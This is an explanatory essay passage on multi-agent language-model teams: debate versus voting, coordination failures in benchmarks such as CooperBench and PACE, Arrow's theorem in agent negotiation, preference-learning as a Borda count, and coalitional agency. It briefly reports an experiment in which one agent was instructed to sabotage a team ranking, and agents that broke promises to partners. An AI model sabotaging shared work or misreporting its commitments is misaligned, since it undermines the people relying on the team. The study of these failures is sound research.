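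When agents all want the right answer but give different ones, they disagree about a fact, and the best procedure for them is the one that finds the right answer most often. Tillmann treats each agent's answer as its preference and infers from Arrow's theorem that no optimal procedure exists. This doesn't follow, because Arrow's conditions don't measure accuracy. If we knew how reliable each agent was and how much their errors overlapped, we could work out the most accurate way to combine their answers. A team that votes separately on connected questions can still contradict itself, as the three judges did.

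### One agent or several

A team of five agents that talk for three rounds makes about 15 calls to a language model. If it beats a single answer from one model, the extra computation may be the reason. A fairer test gives the single model several attempts and takes its most common answer.

*Debate or Vote* (2025) compared single answers with debates and majority votes among five agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, averages its results over 14 combinations of model and test. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, five agents that debated were right 71.5% of the time, and a majority vote among five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Longer debates didn't help much either. In one set of small models, average accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% in the first round to 40% in the fifth, while accuracy on a test of common sense rose from 82%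 to 83%.

*PACE* uses a simple model to explain how talking can lower agents' accuracy. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. If 75% of the agents start out right, the round corrects 5% of the agents and misleads 7.5%, so accuracy falls to 72.5%. If only half start out right, it rises to 55%. Accuracy moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 67%, so talking harms only groups that start above that level. In an experiment with a small model, debates ended with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

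Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies. In 74% of 474 comparisons, the team did no better than a single model that had several attempts or a similar budget. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this figure doesn't show how often teams fail in general.

In theory, discussion should help little when all the agents have the same evidence, because their messages can't add any information about the answer. Everything in them comes from that evidence or from chance. Similarly, Tran and Kiela (2026) point out in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that a summary passed between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. Neither result proves that teams must do worse, since agents also spend more time on a problem when they discuss it.

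Tran and Kiela gave teams and single agents the same amount of reasoning text on multi-step questions. The single agent generally did as well or better, except when that amount was smallest. They expect teams to catch up when one model makes poor use of a long or confusing text. *At Equal Inference Cost* (2026) found that with the same number of model calls, a team scored 1.5 percentage points higher than a single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team only tied with the single agent when it used two to three times the computation.

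The results vary much more when agents must act as well as answer questions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched computation. On financial analysis, the best structure raised the average success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study news and regulation while others read company filings or assessed operations, and a coordinator combined their findings.

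On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every team structure did worse than a single agent, and the worst structure reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see. Across all the tasks tested, teams did 0.3% worse on average than a single agent. They tended to do worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

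The effect of dividing up work also depends on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026), a paper on writing programs and proving them correct, reports that dividing the work into subgoals helped Gemini 3 but not GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Opus.

### What goes wrong in teams with a shared goal

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to the same program, working on its own copy and exchanging messages with its partner. The features were compatible, and the pair succeeded only if both worked after the copies were merged. Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. In a smaller test, success fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

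Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not make them more successful. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failures by hand. In 42%, an agent had explained its plans but its partner acted as if it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example because a question went unanswered. None of these is a conflict of goals. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to networks of computers, which can also hold inconsistent information and have to wait for their slowest members.

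Agents can also fail to share what they know, as the students did in Stasser and Titus's experiment. In a similar test in *PACE*, five agents all had evidence that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also had part of the evidence for the right one. After a debate, they chose correctly 18% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 92.5% for a single agent with all the evidence. All five agents mentioned everything they privately knew in only 6% of cases.

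Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tried to fix this by giving agents roles, such as challenging proposals, and dividing the discussion into phases. This worked better than any alternative on tasks with scattered information. Over all 45 tasks, however, a single agent produced better results, and the structured team used about 62 times as much text. Using a single agent is simpler if it can read all the evidence.

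Teams of agents can also give too little weight to the member who knows most. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, asked teams of four agents to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. When one agent had an expert's information, the team's error was 79% larger than that agent's own. Telling the other agents who the expert was didn't help. They tended to propose compromises, such as moving an item halfway towards the expert's position. This tendency to compromise also limited the damage when one agent was instructed to sabotage the ranking.

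They also tested teams of different models on standard questions. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust on each question | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
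| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79 |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fall short of their experts by 6.3% to 41.1%, but that range comes from comparing the second column of figures with the last, which a team could reach only by knowing which member was right on every question. Ordinary teams were no more than two points behind the best single model on four of the five tests. Teams that knew whom to trust beat the best model on four tests, though a real team would rarely have such reliable advice.

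All these failures concern beliefs or communication. They are good reasons for a developer to try a single agent first, but they don't depend on Arrow's theorem. Most of the experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better.

### Agents with different goals

Now suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have an agent that negotiates for them over the office lease. If each agent faithfully represents its partner, the agents' majority votes form the same cycle as before. More intelligent agents might find a better building, but they still couldn't find a voting rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions.

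Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, suggest that fairness can emerge from negotiation between agents. Two agents negotiated how to divide scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds and ventilators, among eight patients. One agent received texts on an ethical theory, while the other received either no such guidance or instructions to favour certain groups over patients in greater need. After three rounds, the final allocation could meet standards of fairness that neither agent's own proposal met.

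Chaki and colleagues also infer from Arrow's theorem that no form of debate can guarantee a fair outcome, but fairness to patients isn't one of Arrow's conditions. A hospital could guarantee one kind of fairness by always choosing the allocation that is best for the worst-off patient. It couldn't always satisfy every theory of fairness, because the theories recommend different allocations, but that would be true even without Arrow's theorem.

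Chaki and colleagues write that negotiation "navigates rather than resolves" Arrow's constraint. Their design avoids the theorem in two ways. It produces an allocation for each case instead of a complete ranking, and its measures of fairness use numerical utilities that can be compared across patients. The experiment doesn't test independence, which would require comparing cases in which each agent ranks two allocations the same way but ranks others differently.

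One of their measures, an equality measure based on the Gini index, also conflicts with the Pareto condition. The index is zero when everyone has the same amount, and Hall and colleagues point out that it can favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. For example, it ranks utilities of 0.3 and 0.3 above utilities of 0.9 and 0.8.

Hall and colleagues keep both the Pareto condition and independence, but drop the restriction to rankings. They consider a grid operator who can't accept all the solar power that households produce. The operator could minimise the total amount lost, minimise the largest loss to any household, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the amounts accepted. They cite a theorem that any rule that meets both conditions and responds smoothly to small changes must rank outcomes by a formula that uses only each person's costs. The operator still has to choose the formula,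 and the choice depends on which comparisons between households are justified.

Prakash also mentions Arrow, but promises only that the structured discussion will always end with a decision, a record of objections and conditions for reopening the question. This drops the requirement for a group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions for every set of individual rankings. People who lose can see that their objections were recorded, but the fallback rule that ends a deadlock still has to favour someone.

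### One model trained on many people's judgements

Companies train chatbots partly by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then fit a score r to every answer, so that the probability of someone choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

and train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The formula treats disagreement as random error, as if everyone had the same values and sometimes made a mistake.

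In 2023 the computer scientists Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that this method behaves like a Borda count when people's values differ. The reason is simple if every pair of answers is compared equally often. If an answer wins more comparisons than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, so at the best fit each answer's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank answers by their total wins, as a Borda count does.

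Take the earlier vote in which three people ranked the options A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A. The best-fitting scores give these predictions:

| Comparison | People who chose the first option | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's percentages add up to 120 in both columns. Most people prefer A, but the scores put B above it. Like the Borda count, the method violates Arrow's independence condition, since A would come first if C were removed. Whoever selects the answers for comparison can therefore influence the values that the chatbot learns.

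Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed estimating a range of scores for each answer, which shows where people disagree but doesn't settle whose view should prevail. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues showed that if the scores have to be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the method can even violate the Pareto condition. They proposed a rule related to Copeland's, which uses majority votes between pairs of answers.

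Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggested in 2023 that a chatbot should learn to give answers that people prefer to any rival chatbot's at least half the time. If people's preferences formed the office cycle, the chatbot would recommend each building a third of the time. This is fair to the three partners but gives up a fixed ranking of the buildings. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed estimating separate scores for different groups of people and trying to help the group that the chatbot serves worst, which requires comparing one group's scores with another's.

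Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) note in *Axiomatic Choice* that people also care about how a decision is made, and that they may not be able to express this by ranking a fixed set of options. If those preferences are missing from the rankings, combining the rankings in a better way can't recover them.

### Whether a group has to become one expected-utility maximiser

After such training, the company has one model with one set of scores. A team of agents with different goals might also come to act like a single decision maker, because incoherent choices can leave everyone worse off than they need to be. Suppose that agents acting for Ana and Ben make many decisions together. On Monday they accept a change that lowers Ana's utility by 3 units and raises Ben's by 1. On Tuesday they reject a change that would lower Ana's by 1 and raise Ben's by 2. If they had done the opposite on both days, Ana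 would be 2 units better off and Ben 1.

They could avoid this mistake by fixing how much a unit for Ana counts relative to a unit for Ben. Any weights that justify accepting Monday's change also justify accepting Tuesday's. If the agents can also use lotteries, then by Critch's result, every plan with no such gains left to make follows weights of this kind. These weights shift with the evidence if the agents' beliefs differ.

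This is a good argument when the agents expect to make many decisions together, report their utilities honestly and can enforce a deal. It is weaker without those conditions, and it doesn't determine the weights. It also doesn't help with a single choice such as the office lease, where every building is Pareto efficient.

**Subagents with vetoes.** In the 2019 essay *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argued that a system can avoid money pumps without having a single utility function. For example, it could be a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. In the office example, the firm would stay in building A because Ana would veto any move, and the broker would earn nothing. But if the firm had started in B, it would have stayed there, so the result depends on the starting point, and the group can't say which building is better.

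Vetoes can also block changes that would together benefit everyone. Suppose one change would make Ana 10 units better off and Ben 1 unit worse off, and another would do the reverse. If each can veto, neither change goes through, although the two together would leave both people 9 units better off. In 2023 Wentworth and David Lorell used this kind of reasoning against the earlier proposal. They argued that members would agree in advance to allow some changes they dislike in return for others, using lotteries where necessary, until the committee acted like a utility maximiser. This depends on members keeping their promises, so an agent whose partner breaks promises as often as the agents in *CooperBench* might do better to keep its veto.

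**Geometric rationality.** The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed in 2022 that a group should multiply its members' expected utilities instead of adding them. The idea goes back to John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950, and the grid operator who adds logarithms is also maximising a product. Multiplying removes the need for a common unit, because doubling all of Ben's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking the same. But we still need a zero point for each person, such as what they would get without an agreement. The group's ranking of two options then depends on how members value this fallback, so the rule violates Arrow's independence condition.

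Garrabrant gives the example of a couple deciding which of two cities to move to. Suppose their utilities are as follows:

| Choice | Her utility | His utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Boston | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Toss a coin | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.39 |

The coin toss is best, as it was under Epstein and Segal's product rule. Like them, Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom of expected utility. But if the coin comes up Atlanta, the couple's rule then favours Boston by 0.3 to 0.2. Unless they bind themselves to the result, they will always end up in Boston, and she gains nothing from the toss. Software agents may find it easier to bind themselves than people do.

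If the couple do keep to the result, no other plan would be better for both of them. But they have to apply the rule once, to a whole plan. If they apply it separately to each decision, the rate at which they trade her utility against his can change, and they can repeat the mistake of Monday and Tuesday.

**Coalitional agents.** The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed understanding an agent as a coalition of subagents that keep their own goals. In the 2025 essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency*, Ngo objects that a weighted sum of utilities rewards members for misreporting what they want, as it did when the partners voted on the launch. Ngo argues that a coalition should instead make decisions in a way that gives its members a reason to be honest. The essay outlines a research direction more than a finished procedure, but earlier theorems show what a coalition might have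 to give up to get honest reports.

Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that a voting rule can use chance to remove any incentive to lie without giving one member permanent control. But if the rule works for every combination of rankings of three or more options, and always picks an option when everyone ranks it first, it must be equivalent to drawing a member at random and following that member's choice. Aanund Hylland later extended this result to rules in which members report utilities. If Ana and Ben drew lots for who picks one of their three projects, each would have an expected utility of 0.5. Both would be better off with the compromise project, which gives each a utility of 0.6, but they can't reliably choose it without giving one of them an incentive to lie.

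A coalition could avoid this result by making members pay for influence, if they all value some currency in a similar way. It could also drop the requirement if members could inspect one another's goals. Software agents may one day be able to do this, and Ana and Ben could then choose the compromise without having to trust each other's reports.
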